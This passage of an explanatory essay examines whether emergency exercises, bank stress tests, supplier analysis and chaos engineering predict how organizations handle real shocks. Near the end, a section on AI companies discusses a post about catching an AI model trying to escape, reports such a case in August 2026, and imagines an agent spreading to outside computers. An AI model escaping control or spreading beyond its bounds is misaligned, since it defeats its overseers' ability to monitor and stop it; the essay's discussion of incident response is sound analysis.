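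The objection to a single score is sound. If the six ratings run from 5 for excellent to 0 for missing, the invented ward scores 5, 3, 3 and 1, for an average of 3. A ward rated acceptable on all four would also average 3 but have different problems. Averages within one potential can mislead too. Hospital A's 3.2 for responding combined 3.9 for risk-reporting channels with 2.5 for resources.

The objection is less convincing as a reason not to compare ratings with outcomes. Hollnagel defines a resilient organization as one that keeps up its required operations in unexpected conditions, and anyone can observe whether it did. A profile also allows more precise predictions than an average. An organization with a low rating for monitoring should take longer to notice trouble, and one with a low rating for responding should take longer to act after noticing it. Hollnagel says that monitoring must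 rest on valid leading indicators and warns that people often choose indicators because of spurious correlations. A manager who treats a good grid profile as a sign that the next crisis will go well is using the profile as a leading indicator, so it should meet the same standard.

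## Do exercises and drills show how an organization will perform?

Exercises let observers watch what employees do in a simulated emergency, which seems a more direct way to measure readiness than surveying their opinions. England's health service requires hospitals to test their communications every six months, hold a discussion exercise every year, and run a live exercise and a command-post exercise every three years, as Skryabina, Betts and colleagues note in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020).

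Researchers have mostly studied whether people learn from exercises. They have much less evidence on whether an organization that does well in an exercise will also do well in a real emergency.

### How exercises work

| Format | What staff do | What observers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Sit together and describe what they would do | Whether people know the plan and agree on who does what |
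| Drill | Carry out one task, such as clearing an emergency department | Whether they can do that task, and how fast |
| Functional exercise | Run the response from their real command centres, in real time, usually without sending anyone into the field | Whether commanders can coordinate and share information |
| Full-scale exercise | Send real staff and equipment to a simulated disaster | Whether all the parts of the response work together |

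Organizers can run a drill or a larger live exercise without telling staff beforehand. A hospital that calls its surgeons without warning at 3 a.m. on a Sunday finds out how many answer the phone, whereas surgeons who know about a drill in advance may already be waiting in the building.

Tabletop exercises are the cheapest and easiest to organize, and they can cover a week of events in a morning. But nobody has to act under pressure, and live exercises have exposed errors that tabletop discussions missed.

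Organizers keep an exercise moving with injects, which are new facts given to the players. They usually write the injects beforehand in a timed list, with the recipient and expected response for each. In an exercise about a flooded hospital, the first inject might be a phone call at 9:00 reporting that water is coming into the basement. At 9:20 an engineer reports that the backup generator is in the basement too. At 9:40 a journalist calls to ask whether any patients have died. The organizers can hold an inject back if the players are overwhelmed, or add one if they are finding the exercise too easy.

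Evaluators then compare what the players did with what the organizers expected. Under the US government's Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, they rate whether staff performed each task without challenges, with some challenges, with major challenges, or not at all. Other evaluators calculate the share of expected actions that staff completed. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* reports this share for four Swiss hospital pharmacies, which each took part in two full-scale exercises at least four months apart. On average, they completed 69% of the expected actions in the first exercise and 84% in the second. The time they took to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5.

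The faster crisis team would probably help in many kinds of emergency. The rise from 69% to 84% is harder to interpret, because both scenarios were disasters with about fifty casualties and staff may have learned what the evaluators were looking for. A checklist also contains only the actions its designers thought of. If the phones fail and a pharmacist organizes porters to relay messages, evaluators using the checklist may give no credit for it, although an unspecified surprise would require this kind of improvisation.

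Many evaluations depend on participants' self-evaluations. For example, Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, evaluated 31 American tabletop exercises using self-evaluations, reports written afterwards and evaluation forms. Donald Kirkpatrick's widely used model of training separates four possible effects: participants like the training, they learn something, they behave differently, and the organization gets better results. Self-evaluations are reasonable evidence of the first effect and weaker evidence of each one after it.

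### What the reviews found

The largest of the three main pieces of evidence is Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues' 2017 review of 86 studies, *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* They found that health workers had more knowledge and confidence after exercises, and that organizations often discovered gaps in their plans. But only a few of the studies reported long-term effects on people's jobs or on the response to a real emergency, and the reviewers concluded that it was unclear whether the improvements lasted or led to better responses.

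A later review of 29 articles, by Mahdi et al. (2023), lists how researchers evaluated each exercise. None of the listed methods used the response to a real emergency. In about six articles, researchers relied entirely on what participants said in questionnaires, interviews or debriefings, and in most of the others they used observers, checklists or tests of knowledge. In one of the articles, an Italian pilot study, Djalali and colleagues examined whether a hospital's preparedness predicted how well it would respond, but they measured the response to a simulated explosion at a petrol station.

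Mahdi et al. call exercises an excellent tool for improving disaster response, but also say there is no evidence of a long-term benefit to public health preparedness. The second statement fits their data better. Their review isn't very careful elsewhere either, as they describe drills as the most prominent type of exercise in one place and tabletop exercises as the majority in another.

The third piece of evidence is more encouraging. Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013), in *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, scored hospitals during a statewide tabletop exercise about hazardous materials. Hospitals that had taken part in at least three exercises in the previous three years scored significantly higher than the others. Scores were unrelated to hospital size, teaching status, years of preparedness experience or the number of training courses staff had recently attended.

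This suggests that practice helped in a way that courses did not. Another explanation is that well-run hospitals both hold more exercises and do better in them. Even if practice was the cause, hospitals may have become better at tabletop exercises without becoming better at handling emergencies. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to compare the scores with how the hospitals performed in a real chemical spill.

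### The night of the Manchester Arena attack

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in the Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed hospital treatment. Two months earlier, health workers in the city had held two exercises with similar scenarios. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise in which 108 people, mostly commanders, talked through two simultaneous incidents with about 400 casualties. In Exercise Socrates, staff responded in real time to a simulated suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. Both exercises tested a new plan that allocated casualties to hospitals in advance, so that the ambulance service would not have to call hospitals to ask which had room.

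Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to that year's terrorist attacks, 79 of them in Manchester. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The researchers compared the two groups on 18 questions about training, equipment, communication and performance, and then interviewed 21 people who had responded in Manchester.

| | Had exercised (36) | Had not (50) |
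|---|---|---|
| How well their own training had prepared them (average rating) | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Effectiveness of their own response (average rating) | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Organization's command and coordination (average rating) | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Organization's internal communication (average rating) | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Share who were clear about their main role | 92% | 90% |

The groups differed significantly on only one of the 18 ratings, the rating of their own training. With 18 comparisons, one might appear significant by chance, but that is unlikely here (p = 0.001). So people who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared, but they did not rate their response as clearly better.

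The exercises may still have made a difference. With groups this small, the true gap in how people rated their own response could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 points in favour of those who had not taken part to 0.47 points in favour of those who had. A deeper problem is that both groups worked in the same hospitals on the same night. If the exercises improved the plan, everyone benefited, and some people who had not taken part followed colleagues who had. A survey like this could therefore find no difference between the groups even if the exercises had saved many lives.

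The interviews contain better evidence that the exercises helped. One doctor had learned from Socrates to keep space in the operating theatres for patients with head injuries, and said this changed which patients went to surgery that night. Staff had also found and fixed problems with the blood supply. Another interviewee said officials decided to use the new casualty plan, which was still in development, only because Socrates had given them confidence in it. Hospital staff also treated parents and children together, which one staff member said nobody had considered beforehand. This is some evidence that people adapted beyond the plan, though they might have done the same without an exercise.

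Skryabina, Betts and colleagues describe their results as "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. "Objective" is too strong, since all the data came from participants' own accounts, and people who valued the exercises may have been more willing to reply. Three of the researchers also worked for the department that ran the exercises, although they did not help run them.

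Of the 28 people who took part in Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference, compared with 5 of the 13 who took part in Elsa. Live practice may well be more useful than discussion, but Socrates also simulated a suicide bombing and attracted more of the staff who would later treat patients. Several interviewees thought it mattered that the exercise was so recent, and one doubted the response would have gone as well six months after it.

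### The same attack, as the police experienced it

In May 2016 Greater Manchester Police also took part in an exercise, Winchester Accord, that simulated an attack on a shopping centre by suicide bombers and gunmen, as The Independent reported from the later public inquiry. The force duty officer, who commands the first stage of a police response, was overwhelmed by the number of tasks. An official inspector warned the force of a similar problem that year and told an assistant chief constable that it needed urgent attention.

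A year after the exercise, the duty officer again had too much to do. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'* (2022) reports the inquiry's findings that he failed to declare a major incident and forgot to tell the other emergency services that he had activated the plan for a roaming gunman. By 26 minutes after the explosion, people were struggling to reach him by phone. The officer told the inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed and had withheld the information on purpose. The chair, Sir John Saunders, rejected this and called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity". Responding to the inquiry's report, Greater Manchester Police accepted that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the burden on the duty officer.

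Winchester Accord worked very well as a measurement, because it showed a year in advance which job would fail and at what stage of the response. The prediction came true partly because nobody fixed the problem, so comparing exercise results with real events also requires knowing what the organization changed in between.

In Manchester, both the hospitals and the police had rehearsed something close to what happened, so the evidence is mainly about a threat named in advance. The overloaded duty officer, however, would have been a weakness in almost any large emergency.

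### Predicting the event and predicting the response

Some exercises have become famous because their scenarios later seemed to come true.

| Exercise | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam, July 2004 | A hurricane pushes water over the levees of New Orleans; more than a million people evacuate and more than 60,000 die | In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina broke the levees and floodwalls; between about 1,400 and 1,800 people died, depending on the count |
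| Cygnus, October 2016 | An influenza pandemic causes 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths in the UK | From 2020 a coronavirus killed more than 200,000 people in the UK |
| Crimson Contagion, January–August 2019 | A new influenza virus spreads from China, infects 110 million Americans and kills 586,000 | From 2020 a coronavirus that spread from China killed more than a million Americans |

The planners deserve some credit for these scenarios, but they chose them because experts already considered such disasters likely. A realistic scenario also doesn't show how well the organization will respond. An exercise can predict the response only if it shows what people do and where they fail, and the three exercises differed a lot in how well they did this.

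The Hurricane Pam exercise could hardly measure performance because it was mostly a planning workshop. For five days in Baton Rouge, officials from about 50 organizations worked out what they would need after the storm and began to write plans for it. Some of those plans were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit 13 months later. In *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a US House committee concluded that officials had not fully implemented the exercise's lessons.

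Exercise Cygnus involved about 950 people and led to the correct conclusion that the UK's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. One of the main weaknesses it exposed, the limited capacity of social care to take on more patients, did not depend on which virus caused the pandemic. But by mid-2020 the government had fully addressed only eight of the exercise's 22 detailed lessons, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

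Acting on all 22 would still have left a large gap. Cygnus began in the seventh week of the imagined outbreak, when influenza was already widespread, so the players never had to try to stop it. An exercise can expose weaknesses only in the parts of a response that the scenario makes people use. UK officials did discuss the relevant measures, contact tracing and quarantine, in a smaller 2016 exercise about MERS.

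Crimson Contagion, a functional exercise with 12 states and many federal agencies, came closest to predicting performance. A draft report from October 2019, which the *New York Times* published in March 2020, described confusion over which agency was in charge, shortages of medical supplies, and states that did not know how to request what they needed. All three problems recurred in 2020, when the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to the emergency management agency in March and states competed with each other for supplies. Officials had only about three months to act on the draft report before the first American cases.

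These weaknesses applied to a coronavirus as well as to influenza because they concerned people and organizations more than medicine. The same is true of the overloaded duty officer in Manchester. This suggests that when the next emergency is unknown, the findings in an exercise report that would apply to any emergency, such as who decides and how people get help, are more useful than those that depend on the scenario, such as how many doses of an influenza drug to buy.

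Investigators picked out these exercises after a disaster, as they do with warnings, so the cases do not show how often exercises predict failures this well. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* argues that tabletop exercises are effective only if organizations implement the recommendations. That is true when the goal is to improve, but an exercise can measure readiness accurately even if everyone ignores the results.

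The Manchester inquiry found that some emergency services had no system to ensure that staff learned from the exercises they took part in, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Such a service could hold many exercises without becoming better prepared, which is a reason to be cautious about using the number of exercises to measure readiness.

### What pilots do when a familiar emergency looks different

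Experiments with airline pilots provide the most direct evidence on whether rehearsal carries over to surprises. Pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, where researchers can change one feature of an emergency and keep the rest the same, which they can't do in a real disaster.

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies they had all practised many times: an aerodynamic stall (when the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure during take-off. Each pilot faced the emergencies both as presented in training and less predictably, as they might happen on a real flight. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied a lot from pilot to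 pilot.

Casner and colleagues suggest that routine training gives pilots plenty of practice at responding to an emergency but little at recognizing one. A pilot in a stall exercise already knows that there will be a stall. Staff in a pandemic exercise likewise know that the patients have a pandemic disease, so they don't practice recognizing it, which is the stage at which a real response may go wrong.

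Scores from an announced exercise can mislead an assessor about which organization would handle a surprise better. For example, two control rooms might face an announced loss of power and, weeks later, an unannounced one that first looks like a faulty sensor. If the first room completes 95% of the important actions in the announced exercise and 50% in the unannounced one, while the second completes 80% and 70%, an assessor who saw only the announced exercise would wrongly expect the first room to do better in a surprise. Similarly, all 18 pilots did well in the familiar tests, so those tests could not have shown which of them would struggle with a surprise.

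In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) tested whether less predictable, more varied practice prepares pilots better for surprises. They taught 20 pilots to deal with control problems in a simulated aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practised in a predictable way, with little variation, and the other ten practised the same problems with more variety and less predictability. Both groups then faced a surprise in which they had to apply what they had learned to a new situation, and the pilots who had trained with more variety did better.

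Twenty pilots is a small sample, and the surprise was an unlisted route to a listed hazard, since it involved the general kind of problem they had studied. It is also unclear how far the result applies to organizations. A pilot can use the same principles of flight on many control problems, but a hospital that has lost its computers and a hospital full of burned patients may have little in common beyond the need to coordinate. Still, the result is a reason for organizers to vary their scenarios and keep the subject of an exercise secret until it starts. If a hospital repeats the same bombing scenario every year, its scores will probably improve while becoming less useful for predicting how it would handle anything else.

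### Exercises at AI companies

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two tabletop exercises with AI companies in 2024. In June, more than 50 experts from government and industry, including staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, met in Reston, Virginia, to work through a cyberattack involving an AI system. The second, in San Francisco in September, was about AI in financial services. In January 2025, drawing on both exercises, the agency published a playbook on how companies and government should share information about AI security incidents.

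The playbook is useful, but it contains no scores and does not show how well any company performed. The exercises are also hard to use as a test of readiness because participants already know that AI is involved, while in a real incident a company may first have to work out whether its own system caused the trouble. Casner and colleagues found that people who had mastered the response to a problem could still struggle when they had to recognize the problem first.

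Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios that by October 2026 leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians would react to a large AI disaster. They thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

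An OpenAI spokesperson said the company holds "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which describes a tabletop exercise. The spokesperson also said OpenAI does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe.

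This is sensible planning for a company that expects a political crisis, but it shows little about the technical response. A company could have an excellent plan for its first week of meetings in Washington and still not know which engineer has the authority to shut down a model overnight. Neither the companies' statements nor the article gives any results, such as how long staff took to recognize an incident or which decisions they got wrong, so outsiders have nothing to compare with a later event.

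### Whether planning for future AI incidents is useless

The software engineer and blogger Dean Valentine doubts that advice about how to respond to future AI incidents is worth much. In *Wargames inform present policy, not future incident response*, Valentine (2026) argues that such advice is usually wrong, because people find it hard to analyse an incident years before it happens. He argues that even correct advice is useless, because by the time of the incident the people dealing with it have much better evidence and can see for themselves what to do.

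Valentine's example is *Catching AIs red-handed*, a January 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research. It discusses what a company should do if it catches one of its models trying to escape. Its suggestions include questioning the model, experimenting on it in the situation where it misbehaved, and running better monitoring over old logs. A real case occurred in August 2026, and some of the people behind the post helped investigate it. Valentine considers the post remarkably prescient but can't see how it would have helped, since any competent investigator would have thought of these steps. Valentine sees wargames as different when they lead to policy decisions now.

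The experience of the Manchester police supports much of this. The warning about the duty officer was correct, but it was useful only in the year before the attack, when someone could still have reorganized the control room. The most useful lessons from Hurricane Pam and Cygnus also called for spending money and finishing plans in advance. The pilots' trouble with unfamiliar emergencies gives some support to the idea that specific advice often won't fit the event.

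But the claim that correct advice becomes useless assumes that responders have time to work things out. Investigators who spend weeks examining logs have that time, but a doctor deciding which of several badly injured patients goes into the operating theatre does not. The doctor in Manchester used a lesson from Socrates to make that decision. An AI company might be similarly short of time if an agent were spreading to outside computers while managers argued about whether to cut off every customer. A rule they had agreed on a month earlier could save hours, even if it would look obvious to anyone reading it afterwards.

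Exercises can also help in ways that written advice cannot. Hospital staff who had met at Socrates recognized each other on the night of the attack and trusted each other to do their jobs. Valentine concedes a similar benefit for the post on escaping models, which may have helped put Redwood in a position to be called in. Landman's pilots, who had practised working out what was wrong, got better at handling a surprise without any advice about that particular surprise. None of these benefits requires planners to predict the incident correctly.

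Valentine's argument is therefore stronger against essays about future incidents than against practice. It also rests on a single example, and Valentine asks whether the post informed OpenAI's investigation but doesn't show that it didn't. Still, the argument is a good reason to ask any AI company that says it holds exercises what it changed as a result. The exercises Curi describes have at least led companies to lobby Congress, so they pass Valentine's test as policy planning. An incident-response exercise would need to lead to a different change, such as having a second person on call who can shut a model down.

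## Can you test for the loss without naming its cause?

Like an exercise, a bank stress test can expose only the weaknesses that its scenario touches. A supervisor invents an economic crisis, and analysts calculate how much each bank would lose and whether it would have enough capital left. Unlike most exercises, these tests produce published numbers, some of which were released shortly before a real crisis.

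### Stress tests with the wrong scenario

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home mortgages by mid-2008. From 2002 they had to pass a stress test every quarter. Three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that meeting the standard made the companies' risk of insolvency "effectively zero". Both companies passed all 24 times on their reported figures. In September 2008, about two months after the last of those quarters ended, the government took them over as insolvent. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

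Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered the most common type of mortgage to find out what went wrong. The test's scenario, modelled on a regional housing slump of the 1980s, had house prices falling by 11%, but they actually fell by 18%. It also had prices rising for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages become more likely to default.

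The model that predicted defaults from house prices was also out of date, so a harsher scenario alone would not have been enough. The supervisor had fitted it to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. When Frame and colleagues gave the model actual house prices, it still forecast that only about 0.5% of mortgages would default within two years. The real figure was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. With current data and extra information such as credit scores, the test would have revealed a shortage of capital about a year before the takeover, even with the mild scenario.

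The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia also failed soon after passing a stress test. In July 2011, Dexia's *Résultat du stress test 2011 à l’échelon de l’Union européenne* (2011) projected capital of 10.4% of risk-weighted assets after two years of crisis, more than double the 5% benchmark. (Risk-weighting counts supposedly safe assets at less than their full value.) The bank called the test's assumptions very prudent, particularly those on government debt. Yet the shock to government bonds cost it only €4 million in the calculation, and no government defaulted in the scenario.

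Less than 12 weeks later, Dexia was close to collapse. Belgium bought its Belgian bank for €4 billion, and three governments guaranteed up to €90 billion of Dexia's funding. Andrea Enria, who chaired the European Banking Authority, conceded that the test had not reassured markets, "especially due to the treatment of sovereign exposures", according to City AM's *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*.

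Dexia's bonds were only part of the problem. RTÉ's *Dexia reports record loss of €11.6 billion* also lists its heavy dependence on market borrowing as a cause. That weakness was on record before the test. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 December 2012 on State aid SA.33760* (2014) mentions an April 2011 report in which the trustee monitoring Dexia after an earlier rescue found that its stable funding was not above the required 40%. Someone with no view about Greece could have asked how long Dexia would last if markets stopped lending to it.

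### A market fall with no story behind it

Two failures cannot show whether stress tests are generally poor predictors. In *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, Acharya, Engle and Pierret compared the 2011 results for a larger group of European banks with the banks' share performance over the next six months. The test's estimates of which banks would lose most matched the ranking of actual share returns fairly well. But its risk weights, which determined how much capital each bank seemed to need, did not predict which banks' shares would be most volatile.

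They also tried a measure called SRISK, which assumes that world share prices fall by 40% in six months and gives no reason for the fall. It estimates how much of a bank's market value would disappear and how much capital the bank would then lack:

$$\text{shortfall} = k(D + E) - E$$

Here D is what the bank owes, E is the market value of its shares after the fall, and k is the capital ratio it should have, 5.5% for European banks. Suppose a bank owes €500 billion and its shares are worth €10 billion but would lose 60% of their value. E is then €4 billion, and the shortfall is 0.055 × (500 + 4) − 4, or about €23.7 billion. We can calculate this without knowing which of the bank's assets are dangerous.

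A risk weight derived from this method predicted the ranking of volatility in late 2011. This is some of the better evidence that a test can work without naming a cause, but it covers only one crisis, and two of the three researchers had helped develop the method. Shares that were volatile before a crisis also tend to be volatile during it, so a measure built from share prices has an advantage in predicting volatility.

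### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, a bank assumes it has failed and works back to what could have caused the failure. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) proposed these tests after the 2008 crisis began. According to *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, one reason was that managers might not have wanted to prepare for severe events because they expected the state to step in.

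*Reverse stress testing*, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), a successor to the FSA, defines failure as the point at which the market loses confidence and the firm can no longer do business. This may happen well before the firm's resources run out, as it did at Dexia.

The FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011) lets firms start from a cause (the market sees that the bank has lent too much to one sector), a consequence (others refuse to deal with it) or an impact (it can do no new business). An invented bank that starts from a consequence might proceed like this:

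1. Lenders stop renewing its short-term loans, so it has to repay €2 billion a day.
2. It has €24 billion in cash and assets it can sell at once, so it lasts 12 days.
3. Its emergency plan is to sell a subsidiary, which would take three months, so the plan does not save it.
4. It looks for events that could make lenders leave, such as a government default or a large internal fraud.
5. It borrows for longer periods, or prepares the sale in advance.

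The first three steps hold whatever the cause. The fourth reintroduces a list of scenarios, which the FSA told firms to narrow to the most likely and plausible. This would exclude an event that nobody considers plausible, but the bank would still know that it had 12 days.

The European Central Bank's 2026 test shows how much a test that specifies the loss can still focus on the scenario. The ECB told banks to find a geopolitical crisis that would cut their main capital ratio by three percentage points. Many of the 110 participating banks chose military conflict or disruption to energy and supply chains, according to ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association. Austria's regulator, the FMA, reports in *ECB publishes 2026 Stress Test on Geopolitical Risks results* that the banks generally produced meaningful scenarios but that some of their testing frameworks needed improvement.

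Pielichata (2026) reported in *Crisis?* that some banks had concentrated mainly on tariffs, under a headline that criticized the test for missing the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. That criticism matters less if a bank also worked out how it would cope with the loss. But because the target was fixed, a bank with a capital ratio of 16% only had to imagine falling to 13%, which it would probably survive. Even an imaginative scenario might therefore not show how large a loss would make the bank fail.

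### The longest outage a service can suffer

British financial regulators apply a similar idea to services such as payments. Since March 2022, their rules have required each firm to identify its important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each one, meaning the most disruption it could tolerate. Morgan Lewis (2024), a law firm, notes that firms measure these tolerances in time. For instance, a bank might decide that customers can go without card payments for four hours. The same limit applies whether the cause is a flood, a cyberattack or a bad software update.

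The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 tested this approach about eight months before firms had to comply fully. *CrowdStrike outage*, by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, reports minimal harm to consumers. Firms that had mapped their important services and what those services needed could decide what to restore first. Testing severe scenarios, including some that hit several services at once, also helped. Firms that had traced their suppliers and their suppliers' suppliers quickly understood how exposed they were.

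These findings are sensible, and probably few firms had rehearsed that exact failure. But the FCA wrote the rules it was praising, and it didn't publish how many firms were in each group or how long their services were down. Its evidence came from talking to firms during and after the outage, and a firm that recovered quickly may tend to credit its preparation. Better evidence should exist, because firms were at different stages of compliance that July. The FCA could compare how much mapping and testing each firm had finished by 18 July with how long its services were down the next day, adjusting for how many of its computers ran CrowdStrike's software.

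### How long the parts last

Manufacturers can do a similar calculation for each supplier. David Simchi-Levi, an engineer at MIT, developed a method with Ford that compares how long a supplier's site would take to resume normal production after a disruption (time-to-recover) with how long the manufacturer could keep meeting demand without that site (time-to-survive). If time-to-survive is longer, the manufacturer can keep supplying customers until the site recovers.

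Suppose a company builds 1,000 cars a day. If it has s days' stock of a part, and other suppliers can meet a share a of its needs, the stock runs down at a rate of 1 − a, so

$$\text{time-to-survive} = \frac{s}{1-a}$$

| Part | Cost per car | Days of stock | Share others can supply | Time-to-survive | Time-to-recover | Cars lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | £900 | 1 | 95% | 20 days | 14 days | 0 |
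| Tyres | £300 | 10 | 80% | 50 days | 60 days | 2,000 |
| Brake valve | £3 | 12 | 40% | 20 days | 45 days | 15,000 |

The company runs short of the valve for 25 days and loses 600 cars a day. A purchasing department that watched only its most expensive suppliers would have focused on the seats and overlooked the valve.

In *From Superstorms to Factory Fires* (2014), Simchi-Levi, William Schmidt and Yehua Wei report the same pattern at Ford. For about 61% of the supplier sites they studied, losing that one site would not have affected Ford's profits, but for about 2% the effect would have been very large. Ford tended to spend relatively little at the sites whose loss would have done the most damage, and its risk managers had not previously flagged many of them.

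Alternative suppliers may be less independent than they look. In 2012 an explosion at an Evonik chemical plant in Germany cut the supply of a resin that many companies used in fuel and brake lines. If every maker of the valve needs the same resin, the invented company has only 12 days, and the loss rises from 15,000 cars to 33,000.

The chip shortage of 2021 is a rough test of the idea. Reuters reported in March 2021 that Toyota had required suppliers after the 2011 earthquake to hold two to six months' stock of chips, depending on delivery times, which in effect matches time-to-survive to time-to-recover. Ford expected to lose about half of its planned production in the second quarter of 2021, while Toyota was still largely unaffected. Stock built up because of an earthquake had helped in a shortage that arose mostly from the pandemic. But it ran out, and Toyota planned to cut its worldwide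 production by 40% in September. The comparison also doesn't show whether Ford's own analysis had flagged its chips, so it supports the principle more than it supports anyone's scores.

### Switching off live systems

A calculated survival time can be wrong, so some software companies remove the component and see what happens. This practice, called chaos engineering, became well known through Netflix, whose Chaos Monkey program shuts down servers at random during working hours. In *Chaos Engineering* (2016), Ali Basiri and colleagues at Netflix describe how to run such an experiment. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many videos customers start each second, and predict that it will stay steady. They then cause a failure for some of the traffic and compare that traffic with traffic they left alone.

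Netflix's record is encouraging, with one instructive exception. On Christmas Eve 2012, an Amazon developer accidentally deleted data that Amazon's load balancers (which spread traffic across servers) needed in one region, and many Netflix customers lost service. Netflix was already running Chaos Monkey, but killing single servers had not prepared it to lose something they all shared. It then built a way to move customers between regions and began rehearsing the loss of a whole region. When Amazon had a serious regional failure in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief interruption and credited the rehearsals. The spare region also helped, and the rehearsals depended on having it.

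In September 2014 Amazon had to restart many of its servers to fix a security flaw. Netflix reported that 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers restarted and 22 of those failed to come back, but customers had no downtime. Nobody at Netflix had planned for that flaw, but they had planned for missing servers and had been shutting down database servers on purpose.

Comparisons between companies provide much weaker evidence. Gremlin, which sells software for causing such failures, surveyed several hundred technology workers for its *State of Chaos Engineering* (2021). Teams that frequently ran experiments were more likely to report availability above 99.9%. But well-run teams may be more willing to try chaos engineering, and Gremlin has an interest in the result. A fairer test would follow similar teams from before they adopted the practice and count outages that none of their experiments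 had imitated.

### Whether the damage accelerates

All these tests depend on how much the tester removes. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Elie Canetti and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (2012), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund. They suggest running the same test with a smaller and a larger shock, and checking whether the losses grow faster than the shock does:

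$$H = \frac{f(x-\Delta) + f(x+\Delta)}{2} - f(x)$$

Here f is the bank's profit (negative for a loss) under a shock of size x, and Δ is the change in the size of the shock. If H is about zero, losses grow in proportion. If it is well below zero, they accelerate, and the bank is fragile. Two invented banks, tested at the 11% fall in house prices that Fannie Mae's supervisor used, show the difference:

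| Fall in house prices | Loss at Elm Bank | Loss at Ash Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | £3.6 billion | £2 billion |
| 11% | £10 billion | £10 billion |
| 18% | £16.4 billion | £40 billion |
| H | 0 | −£11 billion |

A single test at 11% would rate the banks equally, and one at 4% would make Ash look safer. For Ash, H is (−2 − 40)/2 + 10 = −11, so a supervisor would know that a slump slightly worse than expected could ruin it.

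H is attractive partly because it keeps its sign if the model underestimates every loss by the same proportion. If the model gives half the true losses, Ash's score is −5.5, which is still negative. But this doesn't help when the model gets the shape of the losses wrong. In the data of Frame and colleagues, borrowers with deposits below 10% were at first about four times as likely to default as those with deposits above 40%, and later about 16 times as likely. The supervisor's old model could not have reflected that change, so running it three times might have been falsely reassuring. Someone also has to choose which variable to test, and a bank with an H of zero for house prices could still collapse if its lenders withdrew their funding.

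### Losses that nobody can see

A test can remove a function only if somebody has listed it. Facebook regularly rehearsed losing data centres, but on 4 October 2021 a faulty command disconnected the network that joined them all, and its services went down for about six hours. The company wrote afterwards that it had never rehearsed losing this network. The rehearsals still helped, because engineers had practised bringing services back without overloading them. In the Iberian blackout, too, recovery went better than prevention. After the CrowdStrike outage, the FCA suggested that firms consider whether their lists of important services were missing any.

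A list of functions is still likely to be shorter and to change less than a list of causes, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. A system with 100 components has 100 single losses, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Shutting components down at random reaches few of the larger groups, while an attacker can search for a damaging one. Organizations can also adapt to a test. Acharya and colleagues warn that banks facing similar scenarios every year may adjust their assets to look safe in those scenarios without becoming safer in the next crisis.

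Some of the worst failures leave the system running. The British Post Office's Horizon accounting system ran for years while its errors made money seem to be missing from branches, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in them. Horizon would not have breached any limit on downtime. A thief who copies a database also leaves it working, and if someone slowly alters its records, the backups will fill up with altered copies. Testers could assume that a system is running but giving false information, and measure how long staff take to notice and how far back they must go to find a clean copy. They would have to plant false records without telling staff which ones.

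## How much spare capacity is enough when the shock is unknown?

The main argument for holding reserves against unspecified surprises is that they can help with more than one kind of shock. The chips that Toyota's suppliers stocked after an earthquake also helped in the pandemic. A seawall helps only against the sea, but an organization can use money, trained staff and spare machines on problems nobody anticipated. Wildavsky called such resources generalizable, but an organization still has to decide how much to hold.

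### What happens near full load

Queueing theory gives part of the answer. Suppose one technician handles a company's computer faults. Faults arrive at random, repairs vary widely in length, and u is the share of the technician's time that they take up. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before a repair starts, counted in average repair times, is

$$w = \frac{u}{1-u}$$

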